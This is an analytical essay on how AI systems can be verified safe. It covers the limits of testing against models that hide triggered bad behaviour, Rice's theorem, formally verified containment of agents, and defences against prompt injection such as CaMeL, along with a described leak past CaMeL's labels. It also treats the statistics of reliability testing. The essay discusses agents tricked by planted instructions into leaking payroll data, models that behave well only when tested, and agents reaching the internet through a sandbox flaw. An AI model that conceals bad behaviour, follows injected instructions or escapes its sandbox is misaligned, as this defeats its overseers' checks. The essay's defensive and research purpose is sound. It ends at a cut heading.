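As clean test results accumulate, it soon becomes unlikely that they come from a model that hides bad behaviour well but not perfectly. However, if the model slips only once in a million tests, testing is almost as uninformative as if it never slipped. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) explains this in terms of a trigger that sets off the bad behaviour. If each random test contains the trigger with probability ε, then m tests contain it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ. For a one-in-a-million trigger and 10,000 tests, this probability is about 1%. In the other 99% of cases, the safe and unsafe models produce indistinguishable records.

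A real company would not know which kind of hiding model it might have. Suppose it assigns a 5% probability to a hiding model that never slips, 5% to one that slips once in 1,000 tests, and 90% to a clean model. After 10,000 passes, it can practically rule out the one that slips, but the probability of the perfect hider has risen slightly, to 5.3%. Further passes will not lower that figure, because it reflects the company's initial opinion about how plausible a perfect hider is, which tests of this sort can't change.

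These figures overstate what testing can show, because 10,000 rewordings of the same request are not 10,000 independent tests. A failure may also be ambiguous, giving good reason to investigate but falling well short of proof. If a clean model picks the favoured supplier by mistake once in 10,000 tests, a single slip multiplies the odds that a model is hiding something by ten, which raises a probability of 10% to about 53%.

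The argument from identical records therefore works against absence claims, but how well it works against rate claims depends on whether the model can distinguish tests from real use. If it cannot, and the company draws its tests at random from real requests, a model that behaves well in the tests will behave about equally well in similar use, whatever its objective. The exception is a trigger that past requests could not have contained, such as news that the favoured supplier is about to go bankrupt.

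### The argument from computability

A third argument appeals to the theory of computation. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives a long version of it, whose core is this:

1. Whether an AI system is safe depends on what it does, and some systems are safe while others are not.
2. A truly general AI could carry out any computation that a computer can.
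3. No algorithm can decide, for every system of that kind, whether it has such a property.
4. Therefore nobody can verify that a general AI is safe.

Premise 3 is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of a program's behaviour, such as "never emails an outsider", rather than properties of its code, such as "has fewer than 100 lines". Rice proved that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property.

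The proof builds on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can always tell whether a program will eventually finish. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for "never emails an outsider". They could use it to find out whether any program M finishes:

1. Write a new program that runs M with M's own access to email switched off and, if M finishes, emails an outsider.
2. Give the new program to the checker.
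3. If the checker answers "never emails an outsider", M never finishes. Otherwise M does finish.

Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every M, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

Gumbau Mezquita and Agarwal both derive a three-way trade-off from results of this kind. A checker is sound if it never certifies an unsafe system, complete if it never rejects a safe one, and tractable if its running time does not explode as systems get larger. They argue that no checker can have all three properties for general AI systems. Agarwal adds that any two are achievable together:

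| What the checker gives up | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tractability | A solver that works through every case | The check may take longer than anyone can wait |
| Completeness | Bound propagation, which computes a guaranteed range for a network's output | Some safe systems get no certificate |
| Soundness | A pass mark on a set of tests | Some unsafe systems get a certificate |

Part of Agarwal's proof repeats the argument from finite cases. To show that a fast and sound checker must be incomplete, the proof assumes that the checker learns about a system only by trying inputs. A checker that could read the toy system's settings would only need to compare θ with 0.05.

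Agarwal also tried bound propagation on a trained network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, which was supposed to output at least 0.5 throughout a square region. The method certified parts covering up to 49% of the region and gave no answer for parts covering 64% or more. Agarwal takes this as a loss of completeness, but the network was right on only 95% of a grid of test points. The property may therefore not have held throughout the region, in which case the method was correct to withhold the certificate. An exact check is easy at this size, because the 32 units divide the plane into at most 529 pieces, and within each piece the output is a flat surface with its lowest point at a corner. Exact checks become difficult in larger networks because the number of pieces grows enormously.

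### What Rice's theorem leaves open

The conclusion does not follow from premise 3. Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for every system, but it does not rule out proofs about particular systems, and engineers have proved many programs correct since the theorem was published in 1953. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, is pessimistic about guaranteeing alignment but also notes that these results describe the worst case and do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

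The theorem may not apply to the language models that companies use today. Agarwal notes that a model with a fixed input limit and finite numerical precision is not fully general in the sense the theorem requires. In principle, someone could check such a model by trying every input, but there are about 10³⁰¹ possible inputs of just 1,000 bits. The practical obstacle is therefore the size of the task, and here too the hardness results concern the worst case. For the common type of network that Agarwal considers, they also assume that P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

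Designers can also make a system easier to verify. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) start from the same theorem and conclude that developers should build systems from parts and operations with proven properties, instead of trying to verify whatever training produces. In their simplest design, a judge function checks each of the model's outputs. The system releases the outputs that the judge accepts and replaces any others with a fixed output that the judge is known to accept. Every output the system releases therefore satisfies the judge, even if the model inside is hostile.

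Two conditions apply, the first being that the model must always finish, or the judge will have nothing to examine. A length limit ensures that a single reply from a language model ends, but an agent that calls the model repeatedly may run forever unless engineers also limit the number of steps. The second condition is that somebody has to write the judge, which Melo and colleagues regard as the main practical difficulty. Writing it is easy if the judge only checks addresses, but not if it must detect misleading emails.

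Gumbau Mezquita objects that checking one finite system does not verify every finite system it might turn into. That is correct, but a company usually needs assurance about the agent it is running. The objection matters more if the agent can rewrite itself. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can tell in general whether a safety property will survive a system's next change to itself. The company could stop the agent after each change and check it again, which takes time. It could also restrict the changes, for example by letting the agent revise its notes but not the code that controls its access to files. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem may then no longer apply, though the agent would be less able to improve.

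Computability is a poor reason to prefer proof to testing. Rice's theorem limits every algorithm, including one that searches for proofs or inspects a model's weights. Gumbau Mezquita also applies the point to AI systems that supervise other AI systems, arguing that any adequate supervisor must itself be a general AI and so equally unverifiable. This goes too far, because the argument requires the supervisor to be capable of any computation, and ordinary programming languages meet that standard without being intelligent. A supervisor can also require the agent to provide evidence that is easy to check, rather than predict everything the agent might do, much as a simple program can check a proof that only an expert could have found.

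### The missing step to containment

Even if all three arguments succeeded, they would show only that tests cannot verify certain claims. It would take further premises to show that those claims can be verified by containment, the form of architectural constraint in which every effect of the model must pass through a limited interface.

Großmann cites a 2021 proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that, for sufficiently general systems, no algorithm can always decide at the moment of action whether the action will cause harm. Großmann also cites 2026 work by Ball and colleagues, who construct language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. A guard that had to decide whether an action will cause harm would therefore face the same kind of limit as a tester.

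A boundary avoids that limit because it requires only an easier check, such as whether an address is on a list. Gumbau Mezquita describes the trade-offs of several forms of containment: a monitor that works in a restricted language blocks any action it cannot express, and a rule that the system must prove each action safe blocks safe actions whose proofs are too long. Seth and Sankarapu add that such controls limit risk only while the arrangements around the model remain intact.

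Anyone arguing for containment, then, has to show that every route to the outside passes through the boundary, that the boundary can detect the forbidden effects, and that the effects it permits are tolerable. Showing that tests are weak doesn't establish any of these.

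## The case for architectural constraint

A nuclear reactor's control rods absorb the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. In the US design of the EPR, a pressurised-water reactor, electric coils hold the rods out of the core. If the power fails, gravity drops the rods in and the reactor shuts down. The *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report* explains that this is why the coils' power supply doesn't count as safety equipment.

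People who favour architectural constraint want AI systems to have this kind of protection. Moon and Varshney give two other examples. A relief valve opens at a set pressure, whatever made the pressure rise. Hardware memory protection stops a program from accessing another program's data, whatever code the first program runs. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* already treated such structures as necessary for protecting stored information.

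Operating system designers require four things of a component that enforces access rules. It must check every access, programs must not be able to bypass or alter it, and it must be simple enough for people to analyse and test thoroughly. A guard on the office agent's email would need to meet all four requirements.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

A relief valve only has to open, but an aircraft's safety system has to keep flying. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, calls the general principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and illustrates it with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct and also have a faster one that is too complex to verify. They can still use the fast one safely:

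1. Let the fast program rearrange the items in the list, but not add, remove or change any.
2. When it finishes, go through the list once to check that the items are in order.
3. If they are not, or if the program takes longer than it should, sort the list with the slow program.

The result is always correctly sorted, whatever the fast program does. At worst, the user waits for the time limit to expire and then for the slow program to finish.

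Sorting is a convenient example because checking an answer is much easier than producing one. With a flight controller, it may be impossible to tell whether a command is correct when it arrives. Sha's solution, the Simplex architecture, rejects any command that might put the aircraft in a condition that a simple, trusted controller couldn't handle, and allows the rest. The Boeing 777 works in a similar way. Sophisticated new software normally flies the aircraft, backed up by a second controller based on the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years.

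*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses a rescue over Arizona in May 2016 to introduce designs in which a guard can override an unverified controller. A student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System detected the coming crash, levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The controller in this case was a human pilot, but it could equally be a neural network.

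The guard must act while there is still time. Let C_A be the set of states in which the system is breaking no rule, and C_S the smaller set of states from which it can go on obeying the rules. With the fallback available, a system that starts in C_S can stay there:

x(t₀) ∈ C_S ⇒ x(t) ∈ C_S for all t ≥ t₀,

where x(t) is the state at time t. A car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, so it is in C_A. It isn't in C_S, because it can no longer stop. The guard has to step in before the car leaves C_S.

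The office agent is easier to guard in this respect, because refusing an action and waiting is usually safe. The exceptions are tasks that do harm if they stop halfway. For example, an agent moving files might be stopped after it has deleted the originals but before it has saved the copies.

For Hobbs and colleagues, a major advantage is that engineers can prove claims about the guard without verifying the main controller. The proof gets no harder as that controller becomes more complex, and engineers needn't repeat it when they replace the controller. The proof does depend on equations that describe how the vehicle moves, and it fails if the real vehicle's motion differs too much from them. Hobbs and colleagues also say that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, even with a guard.

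*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends the Simplex architecture for machines with learned components, because no work before release can guarantee that such a machine will meet only situations its designers foresaw. Testing still helps to set the thresholds at which the architecture's monitor intervenes.

### When a guard has to perceive the world

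Bloomfield and Rushby explain why some systems are much harder to guard than others. A guard needs a local model, which records what is currently around the system, and a domain model, which describes how those things behave. For a car, the domain model includes the physics of braking. Engineers can often write and verify the domain model themselves, so the difficulty is usually the local model.

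A drone might be safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. Conventional navigation equipment can track its position, and conventional guidance can turn it back at the edge. Since no part of this guard relies on machine learning, engineers can verify it in the usual way. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a system "assuredly guarded".

A self-driving car's guard, by contrast, usually relies on learned perception. Even if its calculations are perfect, it will approve driving into a pedestrian whom the perception system has missed. In Arizona in March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman walking with a bicycle. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that used the same model of the car's surroundings would have had the same errors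 in its input.

One remedy is to give the guard simpler equipment, such as a forward-facing radar that triggers the brakes. Engineers can assure such a guard, but it is crude. It does nothing about many other kinds of accident (one US study sorted crashes by human drivers into 37 categories), and it may brake hard for a cardboard box. The main system also has to avoid safe manoeuvres that would set off the guard.

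Nuclear power stations deal with a similar problem by using several layers. An operational system runs the plant, a limitation system nudges it back if it drifts towards trouble, and a shutdown system stops it if a safety limit is broken. Only the shutdown system has to provide the strong guarantee. The limitation system makes shutdowns rarer, which matters because they are expensive and disruptive. Bloomfield and Rushby apply the same idea to AI in a series of eight designs, of which these are the first four and two that add a second perception system:

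| Design | Overall assurance |
|---|---|
| Learned perception and action, no guard | None |
| The same, with a conventional backup guard | Assured, if the guard covers the hazards and people can tolerate its interventions |
| The same, with a guard that shares the AI's local model | None, because the guard inherits the errors of perception |
| Both guards | Assured by the backup, which has to act less often |
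| Two different perception systems feeding one local model, with a guard on actions | Weak |
| The same, with a conventional backup guard | Assured by the backup, which should have to act less often still |

The designs with a strong guarantee all end with a conventional guard. Designers can sometimes make such a guard possible by changing the AI's task. For example, a driverless shuttle on its own fenced track doesn't need to recognise pedestrians.

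In the office example, conventional software can check an email's address, as it can check the drone's position, but it can't check whether the text contains trade secrets, which is more like spotting a pedestrian. Moon and Varshney's method, containment verification, covers only rules that conventional software can check. For those rules, it replaces the engineer's confidence in the guard with a proof.

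### The model as a source of arbitrary actions

Moon and Varshney wrote their proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The method has five parts:

1. **Replace the model with an unknown.** The program contains a call to the model, but the proof gives the checker no information about what happens inside it. The checker therefore has to allow for every answer the model could return.
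2. **Fix the types of action.** The framework accepts only certain kinds of action, each with specified details. "Read a file" comes with a location, and "call a tool" comes with the tool's name. The list belongs to the framework, so it stays the same when the company changes the model.
3. **State the policy over effects.** The policy concerns boundary events, which are the things the framework actually does. If the model asks for a forbidden file and the framework refuses, the event is "nothing happens", and nobody has broken the policy.
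4. **Prove that an abstract design obeys the policy.** The design is a short mathematical description of how the framework should respond to each action.
5. **Prove that the implementation follows the design.** This step is called refinement, and it deals with the details that the design leaves out.

Treating the model as an unknown also means that randomness in its answers doesn't affect the proof, which covers every sequence of actions a run could produce.

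### The soundness theorem

By the theorem, if the design obeys the policy whatever actions arrive, and the implementation follows the design, then the implementation also obeys the policy whatever actions arrive.

Let D be the design and P the program that implements it. At each step the system is in a state s, receives an action a from the model, produces an event e and moves to a new state s′. The policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) that is true or false of each step. It has one version for the design, Π_D, and one for the program, Π_P. The sign ~ means that a state or event in the design matches one in the program.

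The program refines the design if three conditions hold:

- **Start.** The two initial states match.
- **Step.** Suppose s_D ~ s_P, and the program responds to action a with event e_P and moves to s_P′. Then the design can respond to the same action with an event e_D and move to a state s_D′ such that e_D ~ e_P and s_D′ ~ s_P′.
- **Policy.** Whenever two steps match in this way, Π_D being true of the design's step implies that Π_P is true of the program's.

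The theorem assumes that Π_D holds at every step of the design for every possible sequence of actions, and that the program refines the design. It concludes that

Π_P(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) holds for every step i ≥ 0,

whatever actions a₀, a₁, a₂, … the model chooses.

The proof is by induction on the steps of any run of the program. The program's initial state matches the design's by the first condition. If the states match before a given step, then by the second condition the design has a step that uses the same action and leaves the states matching afterwards. Repeating this produces a complete run of the design with the same actions in the same order. The design obeys its policy on every sequence of actions, including this one, and the third condition extends that result to the program step by step.

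The mathematics is fairly simple, and most of the work goes into establishing the conditions for a real program.

### Three actions by the office agent

Suppose the company lets the office agent read files only in the projects folder and call only two tools, one that searches the drive and one that sends files to accounts. In the course of a task, the model produces three actions:

| Action from the model | What the program does | Matching event in the design | Files read so far |
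|---|---|---|---|
| Read /projects/invoices/printing.pdf | Reads the file | Reads a file in the folder | The invoice |
| Read /hr/payroll.xlsx | Nothing | Nothing | The invoice |
| Call the tool "delete file" | Nothing | Nothing | The invoice |

The first action satisfies the policy because the file is in the folder. The second and third satisfy it because the program does nothing. After all three, the agent has still read only files in the projects folder and called only tools on the list. The table would be the same whether the model asked for the payroll by mistake, out of malice or because a stranger's email told it to.

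Now suppose a programmer had mistakenly made the folder check skip spreadsheets. On the second action, the program would read the payroll. The design has no step that does this, so the second condition of refinement would fail and Dafny would reject the proof. A tester would have found this bug only if they had thought to try a spreadsheet.

The agent still needs a rule about where its emails can go. In the part of the PocketFlow proof that Moon and Varshney print, the rule for tools checks only the tool's name. The company's "send to accounts" tool is safe under such a rule because its destination is fixed. For a general email tool, the engineers would have to add a rule about the address, which they could do because the method's policies can refer to the details of an action.

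### The PocketFlow proof

PocketFlow, the framework that Moon and Varshney verified, represents an agent's work as a graph. Each node does one job and then specifies which connection to follow to the next node. The verified interface has four types of action.

Writing specifications and proofs by hand is slow, and this has kept formal verification out of most software. Moon and Varshney had two Claude models explore the code, write the specification and design, and construct the proofs, and Dafny checked the results. If a check failed, the system could revise the proof but not the policy.

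A model that writes a specification after reading the code may describe what the code does, including its mistakes. To prevent this, the model that wrote the safety rules saw a description of the interface and a template for the rules, but not the code. Moon and Varshney call this an information barrier. They ran the system once with the barrier and once without it on each of two agents, one that reads files and one that looks up documents to answer questions.

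Dafny accepted every final proof, taking between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds for each path through an agent's graph. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write). Runs without the barrier used 25–56% more tokens because the model also had to read the code. Moon and Varshney then used Dafny to translate the verified program into Python. When they gave the Python program both permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events.

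These costs are low enough for an ordinary company, and they show that people no longer have to write such proofs by hand. But Moon and Varshney leave larger frameworks to future work, and these may have dozens of action types and more complicated rules for choosing the next step.

### An empty rule that passed every check

Dafny can check whether a proof is valid, but not whether the statement it proves is worth proving. Moon and Varshney therefore put each specification through three checks before the final verification. The first confirms that Dafny can read it. The second removes the substance of the proof and confirms that verification then fails, since a specification that still passed would impose no real requirement. The third uses a language model to insert a plausible mistake into the proof and again confirms that verification fails.

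One specification passed all three even though one of its central rules was empty. The agent that looks up documents keeps a list of the documents it has read and a list of those it may read. The template for safety rules had places for tool calls and approved tools, but not for either list.

With the information barrier, the model used the template's tool list to represent the agent's documents. The labels were wrong, but the resulting rule still required every document to be on the approved list. Without the barrier, the model had information showing that the agent made no tool calls, so it left the list of tool calls empty. The rule "every tool call is on the approved list" was then trivially true because there were no tool calls to check, and no rule covered the documents.

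The three checks missed this because they tamper with the proof's internal structure and do not test whether each safety rule ever applies to anything. Moon and Varshney recommend adding a check that does. The larger question of who can judge whether a specification is complete remains in dispute.

### What the company still has to trust

The proof takes no credit for the model's good behaviour, but the company still has to trust several other things:

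- **The policy.** In the printed proof, the rule for files tests whether a file's location begins with the name of the permitted folder. The location /projects/../hr/payroll.xlsx passes that test, but an operating system normally reads the two dots as "go up one folder" and would open the payroll. Engineers would have to make sure that some other part of the program simplified such locations first.
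- **The matching between design and program.** If an event in the design means something different from the event it stands for in the program, the proof may be valid but irrelevant.
- **The code that converts the model's text into typed actions.** Moon and Varshney did not verify this code. They trust it only to produce actions of the permitted types.
- **Dafny.** A mistake in its proof checker or in its translation to Python could make the guarantee false.
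- **Effect exclusivity.** This is the assumption that the agent cannot affect anything outside except through the verified interface.

Effect exclusivity depends on software and hardware that the proof does not cover, including Python, the operating system and the processor. Moon and Varshney recommend running the verified framework inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can do to the computer. Engineers have usually tested and inspected sandboxes without proving them correct.

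### Why the guarantee survives a more capable model

A test result applies only to the model that was tested. If the company replaces the office agent's model with a more capable one, it has to test again, and the new model may be better at recognising tests. The containment proof already covers the new model, because the theorem holds for every sequence of actions, including any the model might choose that no engineer would have thought of. Hobbs and colleagues describe the same advantage for guards on aircraft.

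This claim depends mainly on effect exclusivity. Moon and Varshney argue that the match between a specification and the running software does not weaken as models improve, because it is a fact about ordinary code. They are right, since whether the operating system has a flaw does not depend on which model is running. But a more capable model is more likely to find the flaw. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe how agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet through an unknown flaw in a service that supplied their software.

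So the theorem applies equally to weak and capable models, but its main assumption may be less likely to hold in practice when the model is more capable. Even so, the company is in a better position than if it had to trust the model. Engineers can read an operating system, repair it and reduce the number of services the agent can reach, but they cannot yet do anything comparable with a model's weights.

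The guarantee also depends on how much the interface permits. If one of the permitted actions is "run any command", the proof rules out almost nothing, but a narrower interface makes the agent less useful. Even within a narrow interface, a more capable model can do more damage with the actions it has, for example by writing a more persuasive lie to an approved recipient.

### McCann's two boundaries

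*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) turns the requirement that no effect escape the rules into a test for any AI system that acts. One boundary encloses everything the system can do, and the other everything its rules cover. Separate teams usually set these boundaries, so they rarely match. This leaves some abilities without rules and some rules about things the system cannot do. McCann calls such rules "theater" because they can make people feel protected.

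The constraints on an office agent could easily have both faults. Suppose a company filters the agent's outgoing emails for confidential data but also lets it open web pages. The agent can put payroll figures into a web address and send them out by requesting the page. The filter also searches every email for credit card numbers, even though the agent has never had access to any.

McCann's test, which he calls coterminous governance, has two conditions. Every effect a system can express must pass through a governing boundary, and the system's basic operations must be sufficient for the computations it is meant to perform. The second condition rules out systems that are safe only because they can do hardly anything.

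McCann proposes to meet both by separating computation from effects. The agent's code can perform any computation, but it can only produce a directive, a structured description of a requested action. A separate component checks the directive and either carries it out or rejects it. Rice's theorem does not prevent this check, because the component only has to look up whether the directive has the necessary permission. In timing trials on McCann's own system, a typical operation took 0.23 milliseconds with the checks and 0.24 without them, so the checks added practically no time.

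A companion paper, *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026), contains 454 theorems that the proof checker Rocq has verified. The result that the two boundaries coincide applies to a particular execution model with four basic operations. *Algebraic Semantics of Governed Execution* (2026) leaves richer sets of effects and programs that do several things at once to later work.

McCann also argues that monitoring cannot close the gap. If a monitor covers 99% of the routes by which an agent can act, and each action takes a route at random, the probability that at least one of n actions escapes the monitor is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. For 100 actions, that is 63%. Real agents don't choose routes at random, so the figure could be far too high for an agent that keeps using the same few tools, or too low for one that is looking for an unmonitored route.

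The test is good for finding missing rules, but a system with bad rules can still pass it. In the payroll example, the request for the web page would now go through the boundary. If the rule there checks only whether the agent may use the browser, the figures still leave the company. McCann accepts this and says such a system will enforce a bad policy as reliably as a good one. He also expects that most existing frameworks would need rebuilding, because they mix computation and effects throughout.

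### Separating instructions from data

To stop the payroll figures, a rule has to take account of where the data in a request came from. CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps track of this. Its purpose is to prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. An invoice might, for example, contain a line telling the office agent to forward the payroll. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain the design, which works roughly like this:

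1. A planning model sees the employee's request but not the invoice. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the details and sends them to accounts.
2. A second model, in quarantine, reads the invoice. It has no tools, and can only return values such as the amount due.
3. The software that runs the plan labels each value with its source and with the people who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy checks these labels and allows or refuses the call.

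The hidden instruction can't change the plan, because the planning model never reads it. But the attacker can still supply false values, such as an email address that the plan takes from the invoice. The label shows that the address came from an untrusted source, so a suitable policy will block anything confidential from being sent to it.

CaMeL and containment verification protect against different things. CaMeL relies on the planning model to write a sensible plan, although its policies can still block some bad ones. Containment verification does not rely on the model, but the PocketFlow policy keeps no record of where data came from, so it would treat an address that the employee typed the same as one that an attacker planted.

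CaMeL checks each tool call only when the plan reaches it, so it may carry out nine steps before refusing the tenth. It also has no natural way to express a rule such as "close every ticket that you open". Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before any of it runs. Their software converts the plan into a diagram of all the states it could pass through and searches for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it describes the path to the planning model, which tries again. The diagram allows every loop to repeat any number of times, so the check may reject some safe plans.

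Unlike the PocketFlow framework, CaMeL has no proof that its labels always work, and Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found a way to defeat them. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when secret data causes the program to change it, but an attacker can exploit a variable that the program leaves unchanged. Suppose a variable starts as "rich" and changes to "not rich" only if a customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable doesn't change, so CaMeL treats it as public and lets the program email the word "rich".

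Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents in which such leaks cannot happen, and proved this with the proof checker Lean. On a set of banking tasks, an agent written in the language resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. It was about as useful as CaMeL with its policies switched off, and switching them on halved CaMeL's usefulness. Garby's team and Moon and Varshney each describe their work as the first of its kind. Who is right depends on whether a programming language for agents counts as an agentic framework.

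A guarantee for one agent may also fail when several work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that when one CaMeL agent calls another, text that the first treated as untrusted data can reach the second as a trusted instruction.

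## How many tests a low failure rate requires

A boundary that stops the office agent from emailing outsiders can't stop it from emailing the wrong invoice to the accounts department. For errors like that, the company needs a claim about how often they happen, and has to decide how many tests would be enough to support it.

### The rule of three

Suppose the agent attaches the wrong file with probability p per email, and each test is an independent draw from its normal work. One test goes well with probability 1 − p, so the chance that n tests all go well is

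(1 − p)ⁿ.

The company runs n tests, sees no failure and wants to claim that the failure rate is below p. If the real rate were p or higher, the chance of a clean run this long would be at most (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, n has to be large enough to bring that chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

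| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence | Time for the office agent to send enough emails for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,600 | about 7 hours |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.6 million | 300 days |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | about 820 years |

These numbers are minimums because they assume no failures. With one failure, the company needs about 4.7/p tests to make the same claim, and with two it needs about 6.3/p.

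The 95% describes the test, which an agent with failure rate p would pass 5% of the time. The probability that this particular agent is good enough also depends, by Bayes' rule, on how likely that was before the test.

Littlewood (2000) argues in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that after a system has run for t hours without failing, one can claim only an even chance that it will run for another t hours without failing. If an assessor starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, the chance of surviving a further s hours is t/(t + s), which is one half when s = t. Such an assessor would give an agent that has run for a month without failing a 50% chance of running for another month without failing.

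Engineers can run enough tests to verify modest targets. The protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has to shut down the reactor when something goes wrong. Engineers need about 46,000 demands without a failure to have 99% confidence that the software fails at most once in 10,000 demands, and Littlewood reports that they ran such a test.

### A test lasting 114 years

Aircraft software has a much harder target. In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in about 10¹⁰ hours. A tester would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure when running one copy, or 114 years when running 10,000 copies at once. Butler and Finelli thought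 these systems were so expensive that testers could usually afford ten copies at most.

Waiting for one failure is also the least demanding test available. By the rule of three, 10,000 copies would have to run for about 340 years without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than the target.

Reliability growth models use a program's whole history of failures and repairs, rather than only its final version. They fit a curve to the falling failure rate as programmers fix bugs, then extend it to predict how the repaired program will behave. Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth.

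A flight controller that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure rate of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input to meet the standard. On the fitted line, the program reaches that rate after 23 repairs. But testers would first have to find the 23rd bug, and the line implies that it causes a failure only once in about 10¹⁴ inputs. Finding it would take 340,000 years. The times for all six programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, and these estimates assume that the trend continues far beyond the data.

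Littlewood explains that debugging gets slower because the bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. Later bugs take longer to find, and removing them improves reliability less. In one command-and-control system, the average time to the next failure rose from 289 seconds after the 40th failure to 1,054 seconds after the 130th. This less than fourfold improvement took nearly twelve times as much testing. Data from large IBM systems suggested that about a third of their faults would each show up only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

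A repair can also introduce a new fault of any severity. Littlewood's cautious rule for safety-critical software is to treat a repaired program as a new one and count only the tests since the last repair. This rule seems at least as sensible for a language model. Retraining the office agent's model to attach the right invoice changes weights it also uses for other tasks, so the company can't assume that its earlier test results still hold.

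### Systems that run rarely but test quickly

Butler and Finelli found one exception. Let R be the time a single test takes, K the number of inputs per hour in real use, t the length of the mission in hours and P the acceptable chance of failure during the mission. The mission contains Kt inputs, so each input may fail with probability of about P/(Kt). The expected time to the first failure in testing is then

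R × Kt / P.

Testing is quickest when K and R are both small, which means that people use the system rarely but testers can run it fast. For the same ten-hour mission and one-in-a-billion standard, with each test taking a tenth of a second, the times are:

| Inputs in real use | Expected testing time before the first failure |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
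| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

They did not expect this to help much in practice. Nobody can slow down a flight controller to make it easier to test, and systems that receive few inputs usually take longer to process each one. The tester also has to check each answer, which can take longer than producing it.

Language models fit the exception better than aircraft computers, because a developer can run as many copies as it has computing power for. Suppose, for illustration, that a simulated office task takes one minute and costs one cent. With 10,000 copies, 3 million tests would take five hours and cost $30,000. Three billion would take about seven months and cost $30 million, which is too much for most companies but possible for a large AI developer.

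A task needs even fewer tests if the agent performs it rarely. Suppose the company uses the agent to submit the payroll four times a year and wants at most a one-in-1,000 chance of any mistake in ten years. That is 40 uses, so each can have at most a one-in-40,000 chance of failure, and 120,000 clean tests would be enough.

The supply of realistic test cases is harder to increase. A company that sends 10,000 emails a day produces fewer than four million a year, well short of three billion. Rerunning old requests wouldn't make up the difference, because repeats are not independent tests. Another model could write new requests, but the tests would then sample that model's output rather than real office work.

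Copying also makes rare failures much more likely to occur in a popular system, because millions of people can use it at once, while the developer can run only thousands of tests at a time.

### Failures per day

Suppose a chatbot answers one billion queries a day, again an invented figure.

| Failure rate per query | Expected failures per day | Time for users to send as many queries as a 95% test needs |
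|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1 million | a quarter of a second |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | about 4 minutes |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 3 days |

A developer that has tested a chatbot 3 million times without a failure can claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one query in a million fails. That rate would still allow nearly 1,000 failures on a first day of about a billion queries. In general, if n tests without a failure come before m real uses, the 95% limit allows up to about 3m/n expected failures. To keep that number below one, the developer would have to run more than three tests for every query users will ever send.

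Testing before release therefore can't support a claim that a heavily used system will never fail, unless the developer tests it far more than people use it. Real use can eventually provide the missing evidence, provided that people can tolerate any early failures and that somebody would notice them. Three days of traffic without a failure would then support a failure rate of one in a billion.

### When the grader makes more mistakes than the system

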